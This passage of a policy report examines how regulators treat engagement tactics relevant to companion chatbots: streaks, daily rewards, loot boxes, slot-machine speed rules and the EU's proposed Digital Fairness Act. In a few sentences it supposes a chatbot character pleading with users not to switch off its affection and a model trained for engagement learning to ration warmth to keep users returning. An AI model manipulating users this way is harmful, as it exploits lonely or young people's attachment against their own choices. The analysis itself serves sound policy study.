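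An off switch makes obvious sense for autoplay, but it is harder to say what it should do in an app whose whole purpose is a simulated relationship. The most sensible reading is that the character could stay warm but would have to stop using its warmth to keep the user from leaving. The operator would need to control the model's replies reliably, and the character might plead with the user not to turn off its affection. Article 29 might help with such pleading, which would be an obvious target because the article bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the digital-fairness rules, as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*.

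The proposal is stricter for minors where money is involved. It would ban paid loot boxes (purchases with random contents) and features that let players pay to win or progress. Virtual currencies in games would be off for minors unless a parent approved them. These rules target games, so it is unclear whether they would cover a companion app that sells random card draws.

The Commission addresses emotional dependence in minors through a separate proposal, the KIDS Act of 17 September 2026, which isn't law either. According to *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026), providers of AI companions that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover some general-purpose chatbots. Roeingh asks how a provider could test for a harm that may emerge only over time.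 The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that such a test is possible, but the trial followed adults and relied on their own ratings.

The reported fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover come from an enforcement reform that is separate from the new rules, Benton (2026) notes in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*. The Commission could impose these fines itself, but only for widespread infringements across the EU. If Parliament and governments weakened that reform, enforcement of the new rules would depend largely on national authorities.

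### Objections from both sides

Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the proposal leaves too much work to users. The Commission considered having companies switch off attention-maximising features by default, but rejected the idea partly because it could disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She expects a repeat of cookie banners, with confusing settings that frustrate people until someone proposes weakening the law. She also worries that companies will defend manipulation by pointing to the off switch.

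Her objection is particularly strong for companion chatbots. A user who is attached to a character is unlikely to look for the setting that makes it act less attached to them. Many willing participants in the Australian gambling trial never proved that they had opted out, even though nobody was pleading with them to stay.

Patrick Grady, head of European technology policy at the American technology think tank ITIF, makes the opposite criticism (ITIF, 2026). He argues that the Commission could not cite clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction, because there is none, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover books and television.

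The criticism that evidence of addiction is thin is correct, especially for companion chatbots. But consumer law has never required a clinical diagnosis. The FTC didn't have to show that JDI Dating's users were addicted to fake admirers, and a ban on nagging is based on respect for people's decisions. The criticism is stronger against Article 17, whose wording depends on compulsive use, than against the blacklist. The Commission would do better to defend the off switch as a way to give users a choice than as a treatment for addiction.

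Lawyers have raised a problem with how the proposal defines vulnerability. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", as noted on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog. Bereavement might meet that test, but the ordinary loneliness that companion apps most often promise to relieve might not.

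Governments may object to the whole design. Germany argued in October that the EU should amend its existing consumer directives, and said the Commission had not sufficiently justified replacing the 2005 directive with a regulation, Eastmoney reported. The Commission estimates benefits of €13.7 billion a year, including the value of consumers' time, against recurring costs to business of €678 million. That estimate covers everything from hidden fees to subscription traps, so it can't show whether the rules on simulated relationships would be worth their cost.

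## How have regulators treated streaks and daily rewards?

Most consumer law on deception and pressure doesn't cover streaks or the small rewards that many apps give for daily visits, because they contain no false statement or plea to stay. Regulators who want to restrict these features have to argue instead that the features encourage too much use, and few have tried.

### Why people keep a streak going

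A streak grows by one each day a user visits and resets if they miss a day. The longer the streak, the more they lose. Someone who misses a day after a 41-day streak needs another 41 days in a row to get back to the same number. Psychologists have found that people generally dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, a tendency called loss aversion. The threat of a reset should therefore motivate people more than the chance to add one more day.

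On Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, two people share each streak. SOMI's *Why Can't We Put Our Phones Down?*, an article by a Dutch non-profit that organises mass claims, describes a 13-year-old who wakes up to a small flame and the number 212 beside their best friend's name. Both friends have to send a photo or video every day, and if either forgets, they lose all 212 days, so missing a day also means letting a friend down. A companion app can create a similar feeling by having the character mention the streak, although only the user has anything to lose.

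Some companies let users protect a streak in advance with a "freeze" or restore it afterwards with a "repair". Duolingo, a language-learning app, lets users buy freezes with in-app currency, while Snapchat has offered one free repair and charged for more. These options make a missed day less punishing, but they also charge users to avoid or reverse a loss that exists only because the company decided the count should reset.

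### Experiments on broken streaks

The main experiments come from *On or Off Track*, a paper by the marketing researchers Silverman and Barasch (2022). Its seven studies examined what people do after an app shows them an intact or a broken streak. More than 4,000 people took part, according to the pair's article in Campaign Middle East. One study used data from a university fitness programme, and the others simulated apps for exercise, language learning and games.

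In one of the experiments, which INSEAD Knowledge describes, participants did three strength exercises and logged them in an app, then did a fourth. The researchers told some of them that the app had not logged the fourth, so all had done the same exercises, but only some had an unbroken record. Across the studies, people were much more likely to continue with an activity when the log showed an intact streak.

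Silverman and Barasch conclude that keeping a logged streak becomes a goal separate from the reason someone took up the activity. The difference between intact and broken streaks was larger when people blamed themselves for the break and smaller when they could repair it.

These experiments measured persistence, not distress or harm. They mainly compared intact streaks with broken ones, so part of the gap may come from people giving up after a break rather than trying harder to avoid one. Silverman told the University of Delaware that the idea for the research came from a man who skipped an activity he had been tracking because he had forgotten to record it the week before.

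Users may stop using a companion app when a streak breaks. An operator that offers to restore the streak spares them some disappointment, but also removes an easy point at which to stop. The operator can do this whenever it likes, because it decides what counts as a missed day.

Studies of teenagers' Snapchat streaks rely mainly on surveys and interviews. These can describe the pressure teenagers feel and test whether those who keep more streaks also report more compulsive phone use, but they can't show which causes the other. No experiment appears to have hidden the streak counter from one group of teenagers and compared their sleep, mood or friendships with those of a group that kept it.

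### What happened when GitHub removed its counters

Nobody appears to have evaluated a legal ban on streaks. The closest substitute is a design change at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Until 19 May 2016, each GitHub profile displayed the user's current and longest streaks of daily contributions. GitHub then removed both counters without warning.

Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reconstructed the daily activity of 433,138 developers before and after the change. Long streaks became much rarer. Among streaks that had reached 14 days, 4.4% of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0% of those begun in early 2017.

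The counters also seem to have led to some token contributions. In streaks of at least 60 days, developers made only one contribution on 36% of days before the change and 32% after it. Such days were most common towards the end of a streak, when developers had the most to lose. Moldon and colleagues doubt that contributions made to save a streak were very useful, though they did not measure quality.

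The effect on weekend work is less clear. Over a full year, the weekend share of contributions fell by less than a tenth of a percentage point across all developers, and by about a third of a point among those who had kept streaks of 20 days or more. Estimates for the weeks around the change are far larger, but range from 2.4 to almost 10 points depending on how many weeks the analysis includes. When the team repeated the analysis using false dates for the change, they found no comparable drop earlier in 2016, but did find similar ones that September and October.

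Few people kept long streaks even before the change. In the weeks leading up to it, about one in 200 streaks that began on a Monday lasted more than a week. If companion apps have a similar pattern, a ban on streaks would barely affect anyone outside a small, unusually committed group. Regulators may worry most about these users, but an average across all users would hide any benefit to them.

GitHub's experience shows that removing a counter changes behaviour, but the study measured contributions, not stress, sleep or burnout, so we don't know whether anyone felt better. No comparison group kept the counters, so other changes between 2016 and 2017 may have contributed. GitHub also left a coloured calendar of daily activity on each profile, which may have weakened the effect. Developers have professional reasons to look busy in public, unlike a teenager chatting privately with a character.

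### Which rules mention streaks?

Of the six measures in the table, only the EU guidelines name streaks.

| Measure | Applies to | Names streaks? | Covers rewards for daily or repeated use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft game rules (December 2023) | Online games | No | Yes, rewards for daily log-ins |
| Florida's social media law (2024) | Accounts of children under 16 | No | No |
| TikTok Lite commitments (August 2024) | TikTok in the EU | No | Yes, points for completing tasks |
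| California's SB 976 (2024) | Minors on services with "addictive feeds" | No | No |
| EU guidelines on minors (July 2025) | Online platforms that minors can use | Yes | Yes, virtual rewards for repeated actions |
| California's AB 1709 (2026) | Users under 16 on social media | No, but the attorney general can add features | No, with the same exception |

The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would also cover engagement streaks, mainly by letting adults switch them off.

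### TikTok Lite

The clearest case of a regulator getting a reward scheme withdrawn is TikTok Lite, a separate version of the TikTok app that launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as gift vouchers.

On 22 April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act over the TikTok Lite Rewards programme and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. In August, the Commission announced in *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) that TikTok had promised to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal. The Commission made both promises legally binding, so TikTok risks fines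 if it breaks them. The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the Act.

The Commission moved so quickly partly because the alleged failure was easy to establish. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of certain major new features before launching them, and TikTok had submitted no assessment. The Commission said that the scheme "may stimulate addictive behaviour", especially in minors, but it did not have to prove that this had happened. Because the case ended in commitments, it did not decide whether rewards for repeated use are unlawful. There also seems to be no published evaluation of how withdrawing the scheme affected users.

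The duty to assess a feature's risks before releasing it would suit companion chatbots, but it covers only platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok's points also had a cash-like value, whereas the currency that Replika or Linky gives for a daily visit can be spent only inside the app.

### China's abandoned draft

China came closest to a general ban on daily rewards. On 22 December 2023 its games regulator, the National Press and Publication Administration, published draft rules that would have barred online games from rewarding players for logging in daily, for spending money for the first time, or for spending several times in a row. The last of these would in effect have barred rewards for spending streaks, though the draft did not mention streaks of play.

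Tencent and NetEase, the country's two largest games companies, together lost tens of billions of dollars in market value that day. The regulator soon promised to listen to the industry's concerns, and in January 2024, after the consultation closed, it removed the draft from its website.

The market's reaction suggests investors expected the rules to cost the companies a lot of money. It is weak evidence about daily rewards in particular, because the draft also limited spending. The rules never took effect, so they provide no evidence on whether a ban would have helped players.

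### The EU guidelines on minors

The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on how online platforms should protect minors under the Digital Services Act. The guidelines list features that "may contribute to excessive use" and that platforms should turn off by default for minors, including streaks, like counts, read receipts and typing indicators.

A minor can still turn streaks on, but the platform should not encourage it. If a minor does so, the platform should warn them about the possible consequences, make it easy to turn streaks off again, and remind them from time to time that they can. The Commission also asks platforms to consider removing some features from minors' accounts altogether.

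The guidelines are stricter about rewards. Platforms should not expose minors to design features that are aimed mainly at engagement and may lead to overuse or compulsive habits. The European Commission's examples include virtual rewards for repeated actions and notifications "artificially timed to regain minors' attention". A plain count of days could therefore remain as an option, but a count that awards coins or triggers a warning at 11 p.m. would be much harder to justify.

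The Commission chose defaults because users tend not to change them. The studies it cites for this concern privacy settings, not streaks, and a teenager whose friends all keep streaks has a stronger reason to change the setting. Still, turning streaks off by default prevents an app from starting a count the user never asked for and then threatening to reset it.

The guidelines are not themselves binding. They set out how the Commission interprets a legal duty to keep minors safe, and a platform may try to meet that duty in another way. The duty exempts small companies and, like the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces, probably doesn't cover apps that offer only private chats. An app with a public catalogue of user-made characters may be covered. The guidelines' advice on chatbots, such as not grouping them with a minor's real contacts, applies to chatbots built into a platform.

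Enforcement has so far concentrated on features other than streaks and daily rewards. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) and *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (European Commission, 2026) list infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. In March 2026 the Commission also opened proceedings against Snapchat over dangers such as grooming and the sale of drugs. Stanciuc reports that these proceedings also examine features that encourage compulsive use, but the Commission does not appear to have made a finding on Snapchat's streaks yet.

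### American laws on addictive features

American state laws have mostly focused on feeds, and both New York and California passed such laws in 2024. California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a service can give a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one selected using information about the user. It also bans notifications to minors between midnight and 6 a.m. and during school hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs California bill to limit 'addictive' social media feeds for kids* (2024). Services could still send a minor a reminder about an expiring streak at 9 p.m.

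Florida's 2024 law lists "addictive features": infinite scroll, push notifications, autoplay, livestreaming and counts of other users' reactions. The list helps determine which platforms must refuse accounts to younger children, but the law does not ban the features.

California's newer law, AB 1709, goes further by barring social media platforms from providing any "addictive feature" to users under 16, starting on 1 January 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026. The bill began as a complete ban on accounts for that age group, but lawmakers narrowed it to design features, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that lobbied for the change.

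The law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026) describes addictive features as "psychologically exploitative", intended by companies to maximise engagement, and foreseeably leading to compulsive use. That description could easily fit a streak, but the law limits the term to addictive feeds, autoplay and anything the state's attorney general adds by regulation. An April version, summarised by the California Assembly (2026), also listed notifications and endless scrolling, but not streaks.

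The omission is odd, because the legislature's findings criticise "reward systems designed to keep users returning repeatedly". The attorney general could correct it by adding streaks to the list, but would probably also have to widen the definition of a covered platform to reach companion apps, because lawmakers built that definition around feeds of posts made or shared by users. The law allows both changes, but Google, Meta and TikTok have already sued to block it.

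### Streaks that serve the user's own goals

Barasch, who co-wrote the streak experiments, thinks streaks can be good for both users and companies. She told the University of Colorado Boulder (2023) that people usually log an activity "when they're pushing themselves to accomplish something", and that the company earns money by helping them keep at it. Someone who wants to learn Spanish may welcome a counter that gets them to practise when they're tired, and a ban on all streaks would remove it.

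Companion users can also have goals they sincerely endorse. An isolated person, for example, may want a conversation every day. So it isn't enough to say that learning is a worthwhile goal and companionship is not.

A better way to tell them apart is to ask what a missed day means for the user. For a language learner, it is usually a small setback, so the streak supports the learner's goal. For someone who uses a companion because they are lonely, a day spent with friends instead is a success, but it breaks the streak. The same is true of a teenager who misses a day because they went to bed on time.

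When a streak supports a goal such as learning, users can also check whether it is helping. A language learner can try to order a meal in Spanish, but a count of visits to a companion shows only how often the user came back. The single contributions on GitHub suggest that, even with this check, people can act to extend a streak rather than to reach the goal. A language learner can do the same with one easy lesson before midnight.

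Some goals also have an endpoint. Moldon and colleagues looked separately at more than 1,600 developers who had joined challenges to code for 100 days in a row. Some gave up when the streak counters disappeared, but others carried on, and many stopped almost as soon as they reached 100 days. A relationship with a companion chatbot has no such endpoint. If the character also says that the user's absence hurt it, the user can't treat the streak as a private record of their own effort.

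An operator that wants to help users build a habit could count the total days they visit instead of consecutive days. The total would still grow, but missing a day would not reset it.

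## How have regulators treated variable rewards?

With a variable reward, the user can't know what, if anything, the next visit will bring. Random card draws work this way, and so do mystery gifts if their contents vary. A user with a 41-day streak, by contrast, knows exactly what another visit will add. Gambling regulators have detailed rules for games that pay out unpredictably, and governments have argued for more than a decade about whether video games need similar ones.

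### How unpredictable rewards work

Psychologists call the rule that links actions to rewards a reinforcement schedule. A café that gives a free coffee after every ten purchases uses a fixed schedule. A slot machine uses a random one, in which every play has the same chance of paying out, regardless of earlier results.

If each action wins a reward with probability p, the chance of getting nothing in n actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1, the average wait is ten actions, the same as at the café, but about 35% of players will have won nothing after 10 plays and about 10% after 22. A slot player who has lost 22 times in a row still has only a 10% chance on the next play, whereas a café customer with nine stamps knows that the free coffee is close.

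People used to rare rewards also take longer to notice when the rewards stop. If a machine normally pays on 70% of plays, three losses in a row are unusual (a 2.7% chance), so the player soon suspects that something has changed. If it pays on 30%, it takes ten losses in a row to be about as unusual, and if it pays on 10%, it takes 34. Persistence can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty. Another explanation, *frustration theory*, holds that people and animals learn to keep going when they expect disappointment, because a reward has often followed it. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) describes frustration theory as one of the leading accounts.

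*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) tested how persistently 122 people at the University of Nottingham gambled on a simulated slot machine. On each turn, participants could bet 3p or skip. The machine paid on 70% of plays for some people and 30% for others, with a pause of either 3 or 10 seconds between plays. Once a participant had won £10, the machine secretly stopped paying for the last 50 turns.

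The published regression implies that, with the longer pause, people used to the 30% machine kept betting on about 26 of those 50 turns, compared with 6 for people used to the 70% machine. With the shorter pause, the figures were about 19 and 8. Rare rewards made people slower to stop, but they didn't make the game more attractive in the first place, since people who won more often also bet more often while the machine was still paying.

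### How far the laboratory findings extend

The participants in Nottingham were mostly young adults playing a short game that gave them a good chance of winning money. Even the 30% machine paid out more than it took, unlike a real slot machine. The team also excluded three people from the group with rare wins and long pauses because they stopped playing almost as soon as they reached £10. Three exclusions are too few to explain the main result, but they may have exaggerated the effect of the longer pause.

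The effect can also reverse when the same person experiences both kinds of reward. Lowe and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people persisted longer with the task that had rewarded them more reliably. This matters for apps because they often offer both kinds at once, such as a guaranteed daily bonus and a random draw.

*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* reports recent experiments that found no evidence that near misses, such as two matching symbols out of three, keep gamblers playing longer, although many people believe they do. It also concludes that how long people play after the rewards stop is an unreliable measure of whether a feature of the game acts as a reward.

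There is decent evidence that rare, random rewards can make people slow to give up, but it comes from short tasks with obvious wins and losses. It doesn't establish that every unpredictable app feature is habit-forming.

### Britain's rules for slot games

British regulators restrict how a slot game delivers its rewards, not just who may play it. The Gambling Commission's *Assessment of Online Games Design changes* (2023) describes rules that took effect in October 2021. The current versions are in the Gambling Commission's *RTS 14* and a related standard on autoplay:

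- At least 2.5 seconds must pass between the start of one spin and the start of the next, and the player must press the button each time.
- Games can't offer autoplay, which keeps spinning without further input.
- Games can't offer "turbo" modes or "slam stops", which let players hurry the result and may make them feel that they control it.
- Games can't use winning sounds or images when a player gets back no more than they staked. Someone who bets £1 and gets 40p back has lost 60p.

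Faster spins increase a player's average hourly loss, which is the number of spins per hour multiplied by the stake and by the house edge, the share of stakes that the operator keeps. With a £1 stake and a 5% edge, someone who spins every 2.5 seconds loses an average of £72 an hour, compared with £36 for someone who spins every 5 seconds.

In its original consultation, the Gambling Commission also gave a psychological reason, citing research suggesting that people with gambling problems often play to escape or change their mood, and that fast, continuous games suit this best. Lonely people may use companion chatbots for similar reasons, but a slower chatbot wouldn't necessarily help them.

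Most of these restrictions have also applied to other online casino games, such as roulette and blackjack, since 17 January 2025, according to the Gambling Commission's *Updates to RTS effective 17 January 2025*. Each game must last at least 5 seconds, compared with 2.5 seconds for slots, though poker between players is exempt. The Commission's *Proposal 2 speed of play* records objections that the 5-second figure lacked evidence and that nobody had thoroughly evaluated the slots rule. The Commission still introduced the 5-second minimum. It also extended the autoplay ban, although it recognised that this could make games harder to play for people with certain health conditions.

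Under an older principle in the standards, gambling products must not actively encourage customers to continue after they have indicated they want to stop. The Gambling Commission gives the example of offering a free game to someone who has chosen to exit. A chatbot that answers a goodbye with "one more thing" applies similar exit pressure, using curiosity instead of a free game.

### Did the slot rules work?

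The official evaluation compared data from a sample of operators for the six months before and after the 2021 changes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average slot sessions per month | 32.6 million | 39.2 million |
| Sessions longer than an hour | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Accounts losing over £50 in a month | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Accounts losing over £200 in a month | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| Accounts losing over £1,000 in a month | 1.9% | 1.7% |
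| Spins with a stake above £2 | 3.9% | 3.3% |

The Gambling Commission concluded that play had become less intense. It found no sign that players had raised their stakes to make up for slower games or moved in large numbers to other products. Fewer people reported playing several slots at once, and leisure gamblers did not seem to enjoy the games less.

The figures are less encouraging than that summary. The share of long sessions fell, but their number rose by about 6% because the total number of sessions grew by a fifth. The rules may have shortened some sessions, or the share may have fallen only because people played many more short ones. Monthly losses barely changed, and players were no better at stopping when they had intended to. The Commission could not tell whether problem gambling had fallen, partly because the national health survey had changed its methods.

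The evaluation also had no comparison group, and the two periods covered different seasons. The Gambling Commission acknowledges that many operators had already made some of the changes voluntarily, which would hide part of the rules' effect. Some had also introduced their own maximum stakes, which could account for much of the fall in large bets. The evaluation is reasonable evidence that regulators can slow a game down without an obvious backlash, but weak evidence that this reduces harm.

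Revenue from online slots has kept growing under the restrictions. According to the Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026), it reached £773 million after winnings were paid in the first three months of 2026, up 12% on a year earlier. The share of sessions longer than an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. Britain has also limited stakes since the spring of 2025 to £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25, which may have contributed to the fall. But some operators also changed how they measure sessions, so the two shares aren't strictly comparable.

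### Banning random purchases

A video-game loot box might contain a character, outfit or weapon. Gacha draws are a common type of loot box. Some governments have banned particular types of loot box, while others have tried to ban them all.

In 2012, Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency decided that "complete gacha" broke an existing consumer-protection rule on prizes for collecting sets of cards. In this format, players paid for random items and won a special prize for collecting a full set. Ordinary gacha, without the set prize, stayed legal.

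The format makes the cost of a full set easy to underestimate. If a set has ten equally likely cards, the first draw always gives a new one, but the last missing card takes ten more draws on average. The whole set takes an average of 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10), or about 29 draws. A player with nine of the ten cards may think they're nearly finished when about a third of the expected draws remain.

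Japan's main mobile-game companies dropped complete gacha within weeks. The ban was fairly easy to enforce because it covered one easily recognised format and a few domestic companies ran the biggest gaming platforms. It did little to limit random draws in general, which remained a major source of income for Japanese games.

In 2018 Belgium's Gaming Commission decided that paid loot boxes were gambling under existing law, and threatened to prosecute companies that kept selling them. Nintendo, Electronic Arts, Valve and Psyonix withdrew theirs, according to MCV's *Belgium isn’t enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*.

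Despite Belgium's “ban” on loot boxes, Leon Xiao, who researches video-game law, found that 82 of the country's 100 highest-grossing iPhone games still sold them for real money. Belgium's justice minister accepted the results, Xiao (2023) notes in *The Belgian ‘ban’ on loot boxes did NOT work*. The finding is unusually solid for this field because Xiao had to get his method approved before any of the data existed, as Peer Community in Registered Reports' *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their “ban”* confirms.

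The study measured whether games sold loot boxes, not how much Belgians spent on them. Some popular games removed them, so spending may still have fallen. But companies that obeyed the law lost sales while competitors broke it with little risk, which gave all companies a reason to ignore it.

Enforcement still looked weak in 2025. *Video games with illegal loot boxes are widely advertised on social media* reports that Belgian users were seeing such adverts, a finding raised in the Flemish Parliament that March. A Belgian court also referred a case against Apple to the EU's Court of Justice, but the parties settled before it ruled. A ruling might have clarified app stores' responsibilities, and a regulator could supervise two app stores far more easily than thousands of games.

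### Publishing the odds

China has required online games to publish the odds of their random draws since 2017, and Apple introduced a similar rule for its App Store later that year. These rules are much lighter than a ban, since companies can keep selling draws if they disclose the odds.

Odds are easy to misread. A player who sees a 1% chance may expect to win within 100 draws, but (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37, so more than a third of players will still not have won. It would help more to show, in real money, what the item costs on average and what it costs an unlucky player. Some games guarantee a rare item after a certain number of draws, so the maximum cost is known.

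Companies can also comply without making the odds easy to find. Most of the leading Chinese games published their odds, but often where players had to look for them. In Britain, the consultancy PUBLIC reviewed 20 games for the government and found that app stores failed to disclose that some of them contained loot boxes (*Lootboxes*, 2026).

### Age limits and parental consent

Britain has relied on the games industry to restrict loot boxes for minors. Under principles published in July 2023, companies should stop anyone under 18 from getting a loot box without a parent's consent or knowledge. Companies had a year to comply.

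Xiao and Mie Lange Lund analysed the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain before and after that deadline. None of the games used effective age checks before letting people play and make purchases, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *Research reveals “non-existent” enforcement of industry-led standards on loot boxes*.

The government's own research reached a similar conclusion. PUBLIC surveyed 2,331 adults and 2,493 school students, and 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes, according to DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026), published on 4 December by the department responsible for the games industry. A third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of what loot boxes were. Far fewer parents said their children had bought them than children said they had. (Xiao was a paid consultant to PUBLIC on this research, so the two sets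 of findings aren't fully independent.)

Parental consent offers little protection if parents don't know what they're agreeing to. Many parents in the survey had bought loot boxes for their children, but far fewer had agreed on a spending limit. Companion apps would probably be even harder for parents to judge, because what looks like a chat app may contain a card draw.

The UK government has agreed a four-point plan with the games industry, covering age checks, awareness of risks, clearer information, and monitoring. Tupikova (2026) reports in *UK Loot Box Plan* that the industry's plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress is too slow. In summer 2026, PEGI, the age-rating system used across much of Europe, also changed its ratings for games with paid random items.

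Brazil's law on protecting children online, in force since March 2026, bans loot boxes in games that minors are likely to use. The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban paid loot boxes in such games and let adults switch them off.

### The Genshin Impact settlement

American regulators have used consumer law against the way a company sells loot boxes, which are random draws for prizes. In January 2025 HoYoverse, the developer of *Genshin Impact*, agreed to pay $20 million to settle FTC allegations. The agency said the company had deceived children and other players about the odds of winning rare prizes and their real cost, according to Graphic Policy's *Genshin Impact Game Developer Will be Banned from Selling Lootboxes to Teens* (2025). Some players had spent hundreds of dollars on prizes. The FTC also alleged that the company had broken children's privacy law, so the settlement covered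 more than loot boxes.

The settlement bars HoYoverse from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. If the company sells them for virtual currency, it must also let players buy them directly with real money, according to *A Kids Privacy Adventure* from ESRB, the American games industry's rating body. The second condition is useful because virtual currency makes it hard to see what a draw costs. A player who buys a bundle of gems, then trades some for tickets, has to do two conversions to work out the price.

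The FTC could rely on hidden prices and misleading odds without having to argue that random rewards are addictive or that loot boxes are gambling, which would have been much harder to prove. But the settlement binds only one company, and a competitor that states its prices and odds honestly could still sell random draws to adults.

### Loot boxes and problem gambling

People who spend more on loot boxes tend to report more gambling problems. A review of more than 280 publications for the British government found this correlation, though the research was still in its infancy, according to the University of St Andrews' *Loot boxes, microtransactions, and problematic play* (2023). The government accepted in 2022 that the two were linked but said nobody had shown that one caused the other.

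At least three explanations could account for the link between loot boxes and problem gambling. Loot boxes might lead people into gambling, or people who already gamble too much might enjoy loot boxes for the same reasons they enjoy gambling. A third factor, such as impulsiveness, might make people more likely to do both. A study that surveys people only once can't easily distinguish between these explanations.

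What a ban could achieve depends on why loot boxes and gambling problems are linked. If loot boxes cause gambling problems, a ban would prevent some of them. If people who already have gambling problems are drawn to loot boxes, a ban wouldn't cure those problems, but it could still stop companies from making money from a vulnerable group. Opponents of regulation are right that causation is unproven, but this second argument for a ban doesn't depend on it.

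The correlation also doesn't affect whether British law treats loot boxes as gambling. Baroness Twycross, a government minister, told the House of Lords in January 2026 that loot boxes don't currently count as gambling because players can't cash out their winnings, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 15th January 2026* (2026). On that view, a game with no gambling licence can sell a child a random prize, while online slots for adults must have a minimum spin time and a stake limit, and can't use false celebrations.

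### Paid draws in companion apps

The card draws in Linky and Talkie closely resemble loot boxes because the user pays for each attempt, the operator sets the odds, and the prize is a particular card. The arguments for publishing odds, showing prices in real money and protecting minors apply to these draws with little change. Most loot-box rules are written for games, though, so lawmakers would need to make sure the rules' definitions include companion apps.

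Some slot-machine rules would also work. An app could easily require a separate tap for each draw and leave out autoplay. The ban on celebrating losses would be harder to copy, because it depends on comparing what the player staked with what they got back, and a card that nobody can sell has no obvious value. A regulator could instead ban celebrations for duplicates or the most common cards.

A draw that requires in-app currency is a paid draw if users can buy the currency, even if some users earn theirs. If users can only earn the currency by visiting the app, they give time and attention instead of money. The British government's plan covers loot boxes bought with real money, directly or through virtual currency, so it would not cover draws that require currency users can only earn. A rule aimed at spending would also miss a free mystery gift opened by the fictional 15-year-old.

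A free draw may be better than a paid one at bringing users back, because it costs nothing and is available again the next day. James and colleagues point out that some mobile games offer one free gamble a day and charge for more. The EU's guidelines on minors are a closer precedent for free draws than loot-box law, because the guidelines discourage virtual rewards for repeated actions whether or not anyone pays. An operator could remove the uncertainty by showing users what the reward is before they open the app.

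### Unpredictable affection

Some critics compare a chatbot's affection to a slot machine, because users keep talking in the hope of an especially warm reply. The comparison has some basis, since a language model usually chooses each word partly at random, and the same message can get a warm reply at one time and a flat one at another.

A companion chatbot lacks most of the features that make a slot machine possible to regulate. The user stakes nothing on a particular message except the time it takes to write. The odds aren't fixed, because the chance of a warm reply changes with everything the user says. Someone who writes about a bad day will probably get more sympathy than someone who asks about the weather, whereas nothing a slot player does can improve the next spin. There is also no separate prize, since one reply may be only slightly warmer than another and people will disagree about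 which. The formula for the chance of n losses in a row, (1 − p)ⁿ, can't be applied without a definition of a win and a value for p, the chance of winning.

This makes the existing rules hard to apply to companion chatbots. An operator couldn't publish the odds of an affectionate reply, and a minimum time between messages would slow down every conversation, including helpful ones. Human conversation is unpredictable too. A friend's joke is funny partly because it is unexpected, and a companion that always answered the same way would be dull and possibly less comforting.

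Making a chatbot consistently warm might not reduce attachment, because warmth itself may matter more than whether it varies. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, each participant's chatbot kept the same warmth setting throughout, and people still became more attached to the relationship-seeking versions.

The case for regulation is stronger when an operator deliberately rations affection. Suppose an app gives each visit a 5% chance of unlocking an intimate voice message, or has the character turn cold at random until the user comes back. The reward is then a distinct event, and the operator has chosen its probability. A regulator could find the rule in the app's code and require the operator to remove it or make the reward predictable, without changing the rest of the conversation.

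California dropped a clause on unpredictable rewards from its companion-chatbot bill, while Oregon enacted one. Lawmakers need to word a ban carefully so that it covers such rewards without restricting ordinary conversation.

A model trained to keep users engaged could also learn to ration affection without anyone writing such a rule. Detecting this would require many conversations, because no single reply would reveal the pattern. The pattern's effect on users is also unclear, because no published experiment appears to have compared a companion whose warmth varies with one whose warmth is constant at the same average level.

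## What do the new companion-chatbot laws forbid?

The first companion-chatbot laws did little about the tactics that bring users back. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that the chatbot isn't human and to have a plan for users who mention suicide. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. It has similar requirements and adds a break reminder every three hours for users the operator knows are minors.

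Lawmakers went much further in 2026, when Washington, Oregon, California and New York passed laws restricting particular re-engagement tactics. China's rules on human-like chatbots took effect on 15 July. Almost all of the state restrictions protect only minors.

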